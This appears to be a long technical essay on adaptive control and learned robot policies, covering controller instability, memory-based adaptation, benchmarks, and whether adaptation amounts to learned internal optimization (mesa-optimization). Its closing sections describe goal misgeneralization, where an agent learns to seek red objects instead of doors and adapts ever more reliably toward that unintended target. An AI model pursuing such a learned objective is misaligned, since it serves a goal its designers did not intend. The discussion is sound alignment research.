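In *Experimental Validation of L1 Adaptive Control*, Xargay, Dobrokhodov and colleagues (2010) recreated the problem for a small unmanned aircraft by adding extra dynamics to its response in a simulation that included the real flight hardware. A conventional adaptive controller followed slow turning commands well, but a faster command set off about 20 seconds of bursting, during which the controller commanded turn rates of up to 100 degrees per second in either direction. The autopilot's fixed limits blocked these commands. Xargay and colleagues say the aircraft would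 probably have been lost without the limits.

### Repairs and guarantees

Later controllers became more robust by restricting adaptation. Some add a leak that steadily pulls the adapted parameters towards zero. Others use projection, which keeps each parameter within set limits.

*Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues, 2013) uses projection to cap the parameter in Rohrs's system at 16.7, just below the point of instability. It proves that every signal then stays bounded for any bounded target signal, whatever state the system starts in. In a simulation with Rohrs's 16.1-radian oscillation, the parameter drifted for 1,377.5 seconds, reached the region near its cap and stayed there. The same simulation went unstable without the cap.

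The theorem's guarantee doesn't cover sensor errors, and bounded signals can still give poor control. With a constant target of 10, the parameter moved in and out of the region near its cap indefinitely.

Xargay and colleagues object that the earlier repairs don't limit how badly a system may behave before it settles. Their method, L1 adaptive control, estimates the disturbance very quickly but passes the correction through a filter that removes rapid changes. If the filter and the uncertainty meet certain conditions, the theory also bounds the error while the controller is still adapting. They report stable and predictable performance in flight tests with artificially added dynamics.

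For nonlinear systems with random noise, *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026) proves stability when the unmodelled part of the dynamics stays below a threshold. If the controller's model is a neural network, the network's error counts as unmodelled dynamics. A larger network may reduce that error without making the controller safer, because it can also respond more sharply to small changes in its input, which lowers the threshold.

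RMA, RAPTOR and LocoFormer have no comparable theorem. Their frozen weights can't drift, and a policy that reads a fixed window eventually discards old errors, so nothing in them corresponds exactly to K's endless growth. But limiting memory isn't enough to ensure stability. Besides capping the parameter, Hussain and colleagues needed the system to be stable with the parameter held at that cap. A similar guarantee for a learned policy would have to cover every state its memory can reach and every body in a stated class.

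These policies rely on testing instead. If a robot succeeds in all of 1,000 random simulated trials, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate under those test conditions is below about 0.3%. This bound doesn't apply outside the test distribution, and the trials can miss a rare but repeatable failure within it. Rohrs's controller handled an oscillation at 8 radians per second but failed at 16.1, so a test that left out frequencies around that value would have missed the failure.

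## Does adaptation widen the basin in kind or in degree?

A policy with memory reads more numbers than a memoryless one, but it is still a fixed function of those numbers. If it remembers the last H positions, we can stack them into one longer vector:

ξ(t) = (x(t), x(t−1), …, x(t−H+1))

The policy is then memoryless with respect to ξ. *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses this rewriting and calls the result the "lifted" system. The rewriting also works for a recurrent policy if we add the recurrent state to the physical state. One could therefore object that every adaptive policy is an ordinary memoryless policy on a larger state, so memory has only given the basin more dimensions.

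A comment under Flint's essay raises a related problem. Anyone can add dummy variables to a system's description and have the system set them to zero at every step. This makes the basin as large as we like, but the target set stays the same size and nothing physical changes.

### The physical basin

The objection is correct as a description, but memory differs from a dummy variable because its contents affect what happens next. Once we include the contents m, the basin is a set of triples (s, θ, m), and a disturbance to m alone can move the system out of it, which can't happen with a memoryless policy. In the scalar system with an unknown sign, a policy that computes b only once recovers if its memory holds the right sign and diverges if a disturbance overwrites it with the wrong one.

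We can also compare the two kinds of policy without counting the extra dimensions. Let m₀ be the contents of memory at the start of a run, and keep only the physical part of the basin:

B₀ = { (s, θ) : (s, θ, m₀) is in the basin }

This physical basin contains the same kind of pairs as a memoryless policy's basin, and adding dummy variables doesn't enlarge it. If it includes pairs that the memoryless basin lacks, memory has changed which physical situations the machine can recover from.

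That still leaves the question of kind or degree. A difference is one of degree if a memoryless policy could have matched it with more training or wider training ranges. Three tests can provide evidence of a difference in kind:

- Coverage test: the policy recovers from a set of pairs (s, θ) that no single continuous memoryless policy can fully cover.
- Range test: the policy recovers outside its training ranges, in conditions where a memoryless policy with the same training fails.
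- Wipe test: the policy fails at first and succeeds later, but the later success disappears if someone wipes its memory.

Only the coverage test rules out every continuous memoryless policy. The range test compares two particular trained policies, so a difference between them may only mean that one trained badly. The wipe test shows that memory caused a success, but another policy might have succeeded without memory.

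### Combinations no memoryless policy can cover

The scalar system with an unknown sign passes the coverage test, by the continuity proof given earlier. Fujinami and colleagues describe another system that passes, in which the uncertainty is about how the system moves by itself:

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u(t), where a is either 1.1 or −1.1

Without control, x moves 10% further from zero at each step, staying on one side if a = 1.1 and alternating between sides if a = −1.1. The memoryless policy u = k·x multiplies x by a + k at each step. To bring x to zero, k must be between −2.1 and −0.1 if a = 1.1 and between 0.1 and 2.1 if a = −1.1, so no single k works for both. Remembering one previous position is enough, because u = −0.21·x(t−1) brings x to zero in both systems, eventually shrinking it by about 15% a step.

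Fujinami and colleagues show this for linear policies, and a continuity argument extends it to all continuous memoryless policies π(x). When a = 1.1, the system stops wherever π(x) = −0.1·x, so a policy that always brings x to zero can't satisfy this equation at any other x. Because π is continuous, π(x) must therefore stay on one side of −0.1·x for all positive x. It must stay below, or x would keep rising. But then, when a = −1.1, the next position after a positive x is below −1.2·x. The same reasoning applies to negative x with the signs reversed, so the distance from zero grows by more than 20% at each step.

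The policy with memory never estimates *a*. It uses the old position in the same way in both cases, and it recovers even if someone overwrites that position, because the error fades along with *x*. Passing the coverage test therefore doesn't require a policy to identify the dynamics.

The example also shows how a difference in degree can become one in kind. If a were 0.9 or −0.9, x would shrink to zero even if the policy did nothing. No continuous memoryless policy can handle two values of a that are 2 or more apart, but a linear policy that remembers one position can handle any range narrower than 4. Widening the range therefore makes only a difference in degree until its width reaches 2, when memory becomes necessary.

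Little evidence shows whether real robots face such combinations, and engineers have a reason to avoid them in training. Biedenkapp (2026), in *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning*, advises against training a policy on worlds where the same action has opposite effects if the policy can't tell the worlds apart. The quadruped trained with rapid motor adaptation never encountered a motor that ran backwards, and nobody has proved that a memoryless policy couldn't cover the quadruped's whole training range.

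Two of the systems described earlier come closer. In PointMass, a hidden gain could reverse the effect of every push, and recorded experience helped even at gains outside the training range. But the records came from random actions taken beforehand, so the agent didn't have to probe while trying to recover. In the aircraft with tilted motors, a policy had to discover in flight which way each motor pushed. The recurrent policy failed on most of the six-motor designs.

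### Fair and unfair controls

The result of the range test depends on which memoryless policy is used as the control. Switching off the adaptation module of a policy trained to rely on it makes an unfair control. A policy trained without the adaptation input is a fairer control, but Kumar and colleagues tested one only in simulation, where comparing against it roughly halved the apparent benefit of adaptation.

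Even the fairer control isn't strictly memoryless, because it receives its own previous action, and a policy can in principle store information in its actions. In the scalar system with an unknown sign, suppose the policy first pushes by 0.1·x. At the next step, it can multiply that push by ten to recover the old position, then compare this with the new position to calculate b. Training may never produce this strategy, but a coverage proof for a real robot would have to rule it out.

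### Benchmark evidence

Packer and colleagues ran the first broad comparison, on six simulated tasks ranging from balancing a pole to hopping on one leg. They tested two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, A2C and PPO, each with a memoryless and a recurrent network. They also tested RL², built on each algorithm, and EPOpt, which trains mainly on the worst-performing tenth of the random draws. Every method had 15,000 attempts per task. The table gives average success rates for the most informative combinations.

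| Method | Fixed dynamics (%) | Interpolation (%) | Extrapolation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C, memoryless | 78.1 | 76.6 | 63.7 |
| A2C, recurrent | 81.3 | 72.2 | 60.8 |
| PPO, memoryless | 78.2 | 70.6 | 48.4 |
| PPO, recurrent | 26.5 | 41.0 | 21.6 |
| EPOpt with PPO, memoryless | 85.4 | 85.2 | 59.3 |
| RL² with A2C | 45.8 | 46.3 | 33.5 |
| RL² with PPO | 22.2 | 29.9 | 21.4 |

RL² did worse than plain memoryless training in every column. But it also did badly when the dynamics never varied, so it had often failed to learn the task. These results are better evidence of how hard RL² was to train than of what a policy with memory can recover from. In a few cases, such as balancing a pole with PPO, RL² did learn the fixed task but still struggled when the dynamics varied. Its one clear success was keeping a pendulum upright, where RL² with A2C succeeded in 99.8% of interpolation tests and scored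 81.8% on extrapolation.

The extrapolation score is also a poor measure of adaptation. It combines three tests, and in two of them the policy trained on a single fixed set of dynamics, which doesn't reward learning to adapt.

Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs*, argued that many of the bad results for recurrent policies came from poor implementation. They used one recurrent network to choose actions and another to estimate future reward, because sharing a network hindered learning, and they used newer algorithms that learn from stored experience. With these changes, recurrent policies learned faster and performed better than specialized methods in 18 of 21 environments.

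On the hopping task used by Packer and colleagues, the recurrent policy matched EPOpt on interpolation and beat it on extrapolation, without access to the physical parameters that EPOpt needs in training. Ni and colleagues raised the extrapolation success rate on this task from 29% to 42% by shortening the history used in training from 64 steps to five. The hidden parameters were motor strength, body density and joint friction. These affect every hop, so a few steps may contain enough evidence to infer them.

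This reply shows that recurrent policies can compete, but it doesn't isolate the benefit of memory. The EPOpt scores came from the earlier study, so the comparison changed the learning algorithm as well as the memory. Ni and colleagues also trained memoryless policies, but with settings they had tuned for the recurrent ones. Policies given the true hidden parameters often did worse than the recurrent policies, and Ni and colleagues blame the settings. The same settings may also have hurt the memoryless policies.

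### A matched test with heavy loads

The clearest result on the range test is in *CARO*, where Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) trained four quadruped policies on flat ground with the same rewards and randomization ranges. The trunk weighed 5.6 kg, and training added at most 3 kg. In the tests, the robots had 15 seconds to walk 10 m, with trunk masses from one to three times normal and on five kinds of terrain, four of them new. Each combination had 1,024 simulated runs.

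CARO, the paper's own method, compares the robot's motion with a simple physical model that treats the trunk as fixed. The mismatch at each joint becomes an extra input to the policy. A filter smooths this signal over time, which gives CARO a short, hand-designed memory with a half-life of about a third of a second. RL2AC, another method in the test, combines a learned summary of recent history with a conventional adaptive controller.

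| Policy | Success across all tests (%) | Success with 8.4 kg added (%) | Success with 11.2 kg added (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, no adaptation | 47.2 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| RL2AC | 61.2 | 44.9 | 0.2 |
| RMA | 81.7 | 84.6 | 36.4 |
| CARO | 87.1 | 87.4 | 64.5 |

With nearly four times the maximum training load, the plain policy never succeeded, while RMA succeeded in more than a third of runs and CARO in almost two-thirds. This result passes the range test. The main weakness is that Yang and colleagues tested only one trained network per method. The large number of runs makes each network's score precise, but we can't tell how much scores would vary if they repeated the training.

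They also doubled the trunk's mass all at once while the robots were walking. Just after the change, the RMA policy slowed down more than the plain one, perhaps because its memory was still based on data from the lighter robot. Averaged over the whole period after the change, though, RMA followed the commanded speed more closely.

A memoryless policy trained with 12 kg loads might also have passed, and then the advantage would be one of degree. Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, show that widening the training ranges changes what counts as extrapolation. They trained three kinds of algorithm on 18 tasks with five levels of randomization. Their harder test conditions lay wholly outside the narrow training ranges, partly outside the moderate ones, and inside the two broadest. Randomization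 could help all three algorithms, but its effect depended on the task and the level. They didn't vary memory, so their results don't show whether it would have helped where wider ranges did not.

A policy without history may perform poorly once the randomization ranges are wide enough. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning-Based Locomotion for Resource-Constrained Quadrupeds with Exteroceptive Sensing*, a 2025 study of small quadrupeds, policies trained without past observations performed inconsistently under heavy randomization. *VIRAL* (2025) found that humanoid policies with a history beat a single-step policy, and that longer histories helped further. But a history can also help a policy estimate speeds and filter out sensor noise, so these gains don't prove that the policies inferred the dynamics.

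An experiment could test this by repeatedly widening the training ranges for both a memoryless policy and an adaptive one. If the memoryless policy stopped improving while the adaptive one continued to improve, that would be evidence, though not proof, of a difference in kind.

### Success that depends on memory

In the best example of a direct memory wipe, OpenAI's robot hand became slower but rarely failed. Memory had therefore improved its speed and not its ability to do the task, which is a difference in degree.

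LocoFormer's result on a biped without ankle motors looks more like a difference in kind, since the robot fell in the first trial and walked in the third. But nobody ran the third trial with the policy's memory erased, so luck could also explain the success. If a memoryless policy with some randomness in its actions succeeds in 30% of attempts, it has a 66% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts.

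If each reset returns the robot to the same range of starting states and its hidden parameters stay the same, a third trial with wiped memory is equivalent to a first trial, so a large set of first trials can replace the missing wipe. Liu and colleagues made a similar comparison in simulation, where five seconds of practice raised the average score of another ankleless biped, TRON1. In one recorded run, TRON1 fell in the early trials and was walking by the fourth. Memory can therefore help after a fall, but the average score was already high without practice.

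AdA provides stronger evidence, because extra trials raised its score on most of its 1,000 test tasks. When a wrong guess about a hidden rule can ruin a trial, a policy that remembers the result can avoid repeating the mistake, while one without information about the rule has to guess again every time. However, learning which objects combine is a different problem from balancing on an unfamiliar body.

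### Who resets the system?

Improvement across trials requires something to restart the task. A fallen robot that can't stand up has left its basin, even if its memory contains a lot about the fall. When a person lifts it, the system that recovers consists of the robot, the ground and the person. Flint's definition allows for this larger system, but we can't then give the policy all the credit for the recovery.

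A memoryless policy should get as many attempts as the adaptive policy it is compared with. Packer and colleagues gave RL² two attempts and scored only the second. They reasoned that a memoryless policy should do equally well on either attempt, so it didn't need a second one.

Resets also make memory more valuable by removing evidence from the physical state. In the Attractor simulation, the point's motion usually reveals which hidden corner is pulling it, so information about the corner was worth only 0.112 nats across ordinary runs. Smirnov and colleagues found that it was worth about 1.0 nats immediately after a reset of position and velocity. A policy that kept its memory through the reset could still have this information, while a memoryless policy would have to infer the corner again from the point's motion.

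This helps only if the reset leaves both the hidden parameters and the memory unchanged. If the fall damages a motor, the memory describes the robot as it was before the damage. If the operator restarts the computer, the memory may be lost. The recoveries of RAPTOR's quadrotors and of the quadruped with severed legs are stronger in this respect, because they happened within a single run. A robot that could stand up by itself would also need no outside help, and its basin would include the fallen position.

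### When the target changes too

So far, the target has stayed the same while the dynamics changed. But policies get their targets in different ways:

- Training can fix the target in the weights. The reward that trained Kumar and colleagues' quadruped favoured walking forwards, and the policy had no input for a different goal.
- An operator or another program can supply the target, as with the orientations given to OpenAI's hand or the positions given to RAPTOR.
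- The policy can infer the target from reward. RL²'s maze policy had to find a hidden goal and remember where it was.

Ni and colleagues note that hidden features usually affect the reward in meta-reinforcement learning, but the dynamics in research on robustness and generalization. Good results in one area are therefore limited evidence about the other. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) claims only that agents with memory can generalize well to unseen dynamics when the task stays the same.

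A policy that infers its target can easily pass a version of the coverage test. In an example from Biedenkapp, an agent chooses 0 or 1 and earns a point if its choice differs from a hidden value. If both hidden values are equally likely, every memoryless policy averages half a point per attempt, whether or not it chooses at random. A policy that remembers its first result can earn a point on every later attempt. This is a difference in kind, but it doesn't show recovery, because the policy has only learned what to aim for.

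Flint's definition can include such cases if the target depends on the hidden parameters. Let G(θ) be the set of successful states when the hidden parameters are θ. The target set then becomes

{ (s, θ) : s is in G(θ) }

If someone moves the goal in the maze, G(θ) changes but this set of pairs does not. The policy recovers if it finds the new goal. Wiping its memory also harms it more than it harmed OpenAI's hand, because the maze policy would have to search for the goal again, while the hand still received its goal as an input.

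Another comment under Flint's essay proposes a measure of this broader ability. An object solves a task if adding it to the task's environment creates an optimizing system for that task's target set. Its generality depends on how many tasks it solves, how diverse they are, and how quickly and robustly it solves them.

In reply, Flint considered a robot that can move a vase to any location a user specifies. The robot seems slightly general, but each new location changes its memory, so strictly speaking a different object solves each task. He suggested treating such a system as a function that takes a goal and returns an object. RAPTOR fits this description because something outside the policy supplies each target position. The maze policy doesn't need this treatment, since the same object starts every maze and finds the goal itself.

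The proposed measure depends on how tasks are counted, since a robot that can run at any speed up to 3 m/s could be said to solve one task or infinitely many. It also doesn't isolate adaptation. A memoryless policy that receives its goal as an input could solve thousands of tasks and still fall when someone adds a heavy crate, while the RMA quadruped has only one target but can pursue it while carrying many different loads.

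## What would make adaptation a form of internal optimization?

An adaptive policy performs internal optimization only if it compares the predicted results of several possible actions and chooses the one that scores best. When a quadruped keeps walking while carrying a heavy crate, its network may be comparing possible steps in this way, or it may be applying a fixed rule that takes an estimate of the load as an input. Both kinds of policy can recover from exactly the same situations.

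The idea of internal optimization comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). It defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". Training is an optimizer because it searches for good network weights. If the trained network also searches in this way, it is a mesa-optimizer, and its objective is the mesa-objective. Training selects networks by their results, so the mesa-objective can differ from the reward the engineers wrote.

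Under this definition, behaviour alone can't show that something is an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it runs no search; its designer did the optimizing. Flint's definition depends only on the states a whole system tends toward, so a heated room with a thermostat qualifies as an optimizing system. The thermostat itself is not an optimizer under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, because it runs no search.

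In the scalar system, the push u that brings x closest to zero minimizes (x + b·u)². A policy could calculate u = −x/b from a formula, or it could try a hundred values of u, predict the result of each and keep the best. The pushes would be almost identical, but only the policy that searches meets the definition. The difference matters when the target changes, because the formula then gives the wrong push, while the search needs only a new way of scoring the results.

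### Four ways to choose an action

An adaptive policy might do any of four things, and a familiar system illustrates each.

A thermostat reacts. It turns the heater on when the temperature falls below a setting, and past temperatures make no difference.

A Kalman filter infers. It is a standard method for estimating a hidden quantity from noisy measurements, by repeatedly correcting a prediction. For the scalar system with a fixed b, the correction after each push is

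b̂ ← b̂ + K·(x(t+1) − x(t) − b̂·u(t))

where b̂ is the estimate and the gain K shrinks as the estimate becomes more certain. The filter doesn't choose actions, so a separate rule has to turn b̂ into a push. The adaptation module in RMA has a similar role.

A bandit learner applies a learning rule to reward. It stores a value for each slot machine, moves that value towards each new payout from the machine, and usually plays the machine with the highest value.

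A tree search, as in a chess program, compares plans. It predicts where different sequences of moves would lead and scores the resulting positions.

| System | What changes with experience | How it contributes to the choice of action | Internal optimization? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Nothing | Compares one reading with a setting | No |
| Kalman filter | An estimate | Passes the estimate to a separate rule | No |
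| Bandit learner | A stored value for each action | Usually picks the highest stored value | Borderline |
| Tree search | Nothing, necessarily | Predicts and scores many sequences of moves | Yes |

The bandit learner is borderline because picking the highest of several stored values is a kind of comparison. But an image classifier also outputs the label with the highest score, and Hubinger and colleagues say that classifiers are not, in general, optimizers. One way to distinguish optimizers from other systems is to change what counts as a good result. Suppose the machines pay out in two currencies and one becomes worthless. A planner that has stored which machine pays in which currency can rescore its options immediately. The bandit learner has stored only totals, so it has to play the machines again.

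Inference can also involve a search. A network might compare several possible values of b by how well each explains the recent motion. This would fit the wording of the 2019 definition, with prediction error as the objective, but the network would be optimizing its estimate rather than its actions. Here, internal optimization means comparing actions or plans.

The search must also have come from training, which rules out the hand-written planner in Yan and colleagues' agent.

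### Selection and control

Abram Demski wrote *Selection vs Control* in response to the 2019 definition, which he thought covered only one of two kinds of optimization. In selection, such as training a neural network, a process can generate any candidate, score it and throw it away, and only the final choice matters. In control, a system follows a single path and every action has consequences. Demski's main example is a heat-seeking missile, which can't fly several routes and keep the best.

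A controller can contain selection. A chess program cannot take back a move, but it considers many moves before making one. Demski suggests that a sophisticated guided missile may instead track its target with a simple model of the world and calculate its course from formulas, without comparing options. It would then represent an objective and reason about how to reach it, yet still fall outside the 2019 definition. A policy that identifies a robot's payload and adjusts its gait could work the same way.

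Demski counts the bandit problem as control because the player must accept the result of every pull. All the robots described so far are controllers too, since none can undo a fall. It remains unclear whether any of their networks also perform selection. Demski ended unsure whether his distinction separates kinds of system or only ways of analysing them. Still, whether a particular network generates and scores alternatives is a factual question, even if some networks do so only roughly.

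### The 2020 dispute

In 2020, an online report of an interview with Matt Botvinick, DeepMind's director of neuroscience research, started an argument about RL²-type networks. Botvinick said that as his group trained such a network, a second learning algorithm seemed to emerge in its activity. The group concluded that this requires only a network with memory, training by reinforcement learning, and a sequence of related tasks. They proposed that the brain works similarly, with the dopamine system training the prefrontal cortex to become a learning system itself.

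The report's author called this a relatively clear example of mesa-optimization, and tentative evidence that training has a strong tendency to produce it.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that the result was basic reinforcement learning theory. In a bandit problem, the best policy has to depend on earlier payouts, and reinforcement learning tends to find good policies, so it finds one that does. He compared this to a Pong-playing network whose moves depend on where the ball is. Shah objected to treating the result as evidence of search, and put its value as such evidence at about zero. He didn't object to calling the result a learning algorithm, or to saying that the learning takes place in the network's activity.

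Evan Hubinger agreed that the experiments revealed nothing about the network's internal structure. His 2019 paper had described this line of research, including RL², as the closest that existing work came to producing mesa-optimizers. The two statements are compatible, because a system can be the closest candidate even if there is no evidence that it is a mesa-optimizer.

Shah's argument seems right. Evidence favours a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. A network that searches over plans would improve during a bandit task, but so would one that keeps a tally of payouts and follows a simple rule. The networks' improvement was therefore no reason to think they were searching, though they may have been.

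Nevan Wichers suggested that a network could be following a crude rule, such as choosing the image with the highest recent reward 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. Another commenter replied that such networks do better than this because they learn to track the statistics that an ideal Bayesian learner would need. But tracking those statistics need not involve internal optimization. In Ortega and colleagues' coin example, two counts and a formula are enough for ideal predictions.

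A stronger argument came from an experiment that Wang and colleagues designed to detect planning. In tasks of this type, an agent first chooses left or right. Left usually leads to room A and right usually leads to room B, but each occasionally leads to the other room. Each room gives rewards at a rate that changes over time. Suppose the agent goes left, ends up in room B by chance and receives a reward. A simple learner goes left again, because going left was rewarded. An agent that uses a model of the layout goes right, because right usually leads to room B. The trained network behaved like the second agent, and Wang and colleagues took this as a sign of planning.

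However, a fixed rule produces the same behaviour: repeat the last choice if a usual transition led to reward or an unusual one did not, and otherwise switch. A network trained on this task many times could learn this rule and follow it without predicting anything.

The report's author also found it hard to imagine how Duan and colleagues' network could find its way through a maze without searching. The network does search in the sense that it moves through the maze, but it doesn't compare plans internally. A robot can find the exit of any maze whose walls are all connected by keeping its left hand on the wall, without considering other routes.

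Shah noted that some people use "search" so broadly that any policy that can learn quickly would count. On that usage, every generally capable policy is a mesa-optimizer by definition, so no experiment could provide evidence about whether a particular one is.

Demski responded by separating mesa-search from mesa-control. A mesa-searcher compares options internally, while a mesa-controller steers towards some outcome by other means, as a thermostat does. Demski had thought mesa-controllers were less worrying because they don't plan strategically. He came to doubt this because a learned learning algorithm might adapt to new situations and behave in novel ways even without search.

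He suggested that training might produce such an algorithm because the reward may be too sparse for fast progress, or because the weight updates may be the wrong size for the situation. Hubinger gave a simpler reason. Training can update the weights only after the policy has acted, so if good actions depend on something the policy must learn first, the network has to do that learning itself. This reason applies especially well to a robot with frozen weights, but it explains only why the network adapts, not why it would search.

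Demski also asked when adaptation becomes learning. A network trained to predict the weather where rain usually lasts for days will predict more rain after one wet day. It is only applying a fact from its training, even though it looks like it is learning from a single example. If the weather patterns themselves keep changing, a network that handles all of them starts to resemble a general learning method. Demski saw a real difference between recognizing a familiar task and learning a new one, while Shah thought the difference was one of degree.

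RMA's quadruped is near the "recognizing" end of this range, and AdA is further along. The range doesn't measure internal optimization, because even a very general learner might not search over plans. Demski later edited his essay to say that the evidence for mesa-optimization in existing systems was small, although thinking about the issue had made him more concerned.

### Direct and amortized optimization

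In 2022, Beren Millidge made a related distinction between direct and amortized optimization. A direct optimizer finds a good action for the current case by optimizing at that moment. An amortized optimizer uses a network already trained on many cases and generalizes from them to the new one.

One reader remarked that a direct optimizer sounds almost exactly like a mesa-optimizer. The main difference is that a direct optimizer can be hand-written. RMA instead amortizes both the estimate of the extrinsics and the choice of action. But "amortized" describes how engineers set up the training, and a network trained this way could still have learned to run a small search in each forward pass.

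Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model of when training would favour such a search. Suppose an environment has N variants, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training has a total budget P of optimization, measured in bits, where one bit halves the set of remaining possibilities. The trained network can do x bits of optimization itself each time it is used, but giving it this ability uses up f(x) bits of the budget. Training divides the rest of the budget among the N variants, so the total for each variant is

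(P − f(x))/N + x

The best x is the one that makes this total largest. For example, if each bit of search in use takes up c bits in training, then f(x) = c·x and the total becomes P/N + (1 − c/N)·x. Search increases the total only if N is greater than c. With few variants, it is better to prepare an answer to each one during training.

This suggests that varied training favours internal search, but N is easy to overestimate. A quadruped carrying 5.1 kg needs almost the same gait as one carrying 5 kg, so the 100,000 robots in LocoFormer's training amount to fewer than 100,000 separate problems. The hidden rules in XLand probably fit the model's assumption better, since a different rule can require a different sequence of actions.

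The model also leaves out limits on computation while the policy is running. Hubinger and colleagues expect time limits to discourage search, and they expect memory, large networks and a preference for simple solutions to encourage it. A policy that must act 100 times a second has little time to compare plans, and a network as small as RAPTOR's has little capacity to implement a search.

### Must a good policy contain a model?

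Searching over plans requires some way to predict their results. If good adaptation required a model of the environment, any policy that adapts well would have at least one ingredient of internal optimization. Two theorems from Google DeepMind researchers come close to showing that good adaptation does require such a model.

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that if an agent makes good decisions even when someone interferes with its environment, an outsider could reconstruct a causal model of the environment from those decisions alone. A causal model describes which variables influence which, and how strongly.

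For example, with the rewards given earlier for the robot on a floor that may be icy, running beats careful walking in a single trial if the chance of ice is below 0.2. Let p be the natural chance of ice, which the outsider doesn't know. The outsider tells the robot that there is a probability m that someone has dried the floor, which reduces the chance of ice to (1 − m)·p. If the robot switches from careful walking to running when m rises above 0.6, then 0.4·p must equal 0.2, so the outsider can infer from the robot's choices that p is 0.5. The full proof repeats this inference for every variable that affects the reward.

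The theorem assumes that:

- the agent's decisions don't affect the environment variables that determine its reward
- the best decision depends on the state of the environment
- the agent makes near-optimal decisions under a very large set of interventions, which can alter any of the environment's variables

The agent is also told what has changed, but this doesn't weaken the result, because an agent that can cope without that information could ignore it.

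The assumption about the agent's decisions is the main obstacle here. It holds for a doctor's diagnosis but fails for almost all robot control, because each action changes the next state. Richens and Everitt expected that the result could be extended to such tasks, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a follow-up paper that, judging by its title, does so.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) does allow actions to change the state. The agent has to achieve many goals in one environment, which has finitely many states and fixed dynamics, and in which every state can be reached from every other. The agent observes the full state and never acts randomly. A goal can be a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible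 chance.

The outsider now asks either-or questions. Suppose the robot must step on a certain tile 100 times and can choose between two goals: slipping at most k times, which it selects by first moving left, or slipping more than k times, which it selects by first moving right. A capable robot chooses whichever is more likely. If it switches from right to left when k reaches about 30, the chance of slipping on that tile is about 0.3. For a transition with true probability P, the error of the outsider's estimate is at most

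√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.25 for goals of up to 10 subgoals and 0.07 for goals of up to 100. Richens and colleagues also trained agents in a random environment with 20 states. These agents failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the recovered model was still accurate on average. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent cares only about the immediate result of its next action, its policy need not contain any information about the transition probabilities.

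Later papers relax the theorem's assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that act randomly or observe only part of the state, and requires success on far fewer goals. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that a suboptimal agent can't stay within any fixed failure rate on every possible goal. It instead certifies the world model one transition at a time, from the agent's success on a subset of goals.

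Hidden parameters still make the theorem hard to apply. Cifuentes also assumes that every state is reachable from every other, which fails if we include θ in the state, because a robot with a dead motor can't reach any state in which the motor works. We could apply the theorem separately to each value of θ, but then the policy would have to do nearly as well as one designed for that θ, even while it is finding out which θ it faces. The theorem also requires many goals, and RMA's quadruped has only one. AdA fits better because it pursues many goals, but nobody has shown that it meets the required success rates.

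Recovery doesn't require a model. The fixed-gain policy in the scalar system recovers without one, and an outsider could learn nothing about b from it. This is consistent with the theorems, because that policy is far from optimal. Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem of 1970 shows only that there is a best controller whose action is a fixed function of the state, and this function could give the same action in every state. Both DeepMind papers point out that this is much weaker than the claim control theorists sometimes cite the theorem to prove, that every good controller must contain a model.

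### A model without search

Even when the theorems apply, they don't show that the agent searches. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they prove the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it for planning. The robot on the icy floor needs only the rule "run if m is above 0.6". That rule encodes the fact that p is 0.5, in the sense that an outsider can calculate p from it, but the robot only compares m with 0.6 and doesn't predict anything.

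The same is true of the tile. The 2025 proof requires good performance on only a small set of n goals. A table could list the right first move for each goal, and a fixed routine could then bring the robot back to the tile. This policy would encode the chance of slipping, but Hubinger and colleagues say that a system that looks up a separate answer for every input can never be a mesa-optimizer.

The best reply is that no table could cover every goal, because, as Cifuentes notes, the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with n. A network of realistic size would have to compress its answers, and Hubinger and colleagues argue that a search procedure is a compact way to do this. For example, a program that solves any maze may be shorter than a list of the turns in one long maze. This is a reasonable argument that search becomes more likely as goals become more varied, but it is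 separate from the theorems and isn't a proof.

A network that uses a world model may not keep it in a separate part. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) points out that one network can both predict the world and choose actions through conditional prediction, and that researchers still use the term "world model" loosely. Search also doesn't require an accurate model, since a planner can compare plans even if it predicts all their results wrongly.

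### Why the difference matters

A policy that identifies parameters can fail differently from one that pursues a represented objective. When a policy in the scalar system has the wrong sign for b, its failure looks like incompetence, and better evidence about b corrects it.

Hubinger and colleagues describe a different failure. Suppose an agent trains in mazes where every door is red, and it is rewarded for reaching a door. It might learn to aim for doors or for red things, since both earn the same reward in training. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects, an agent that aims for red things still navigates efficiently, but it goes to a red object instead of a door.

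If this agent has to carry a heavy crate across a slippery floor and adapts well, it will still reach the red object. Better estimates of friction and payload make it more reliable at reaching the wrong target, but don't correct the mistake. In Flint's terms, the system has a wide basin around a target set that nobody intended.

A policy that infers its target from reward, like Duan and colleagues' maze policy, is in between. If someone moves the goal, the policy may go straight to the old location, but it can detect the mistake from the missing reward. A policy that has a fixed objective in its weights and doesn't observe reward during use can't correct itself this way.

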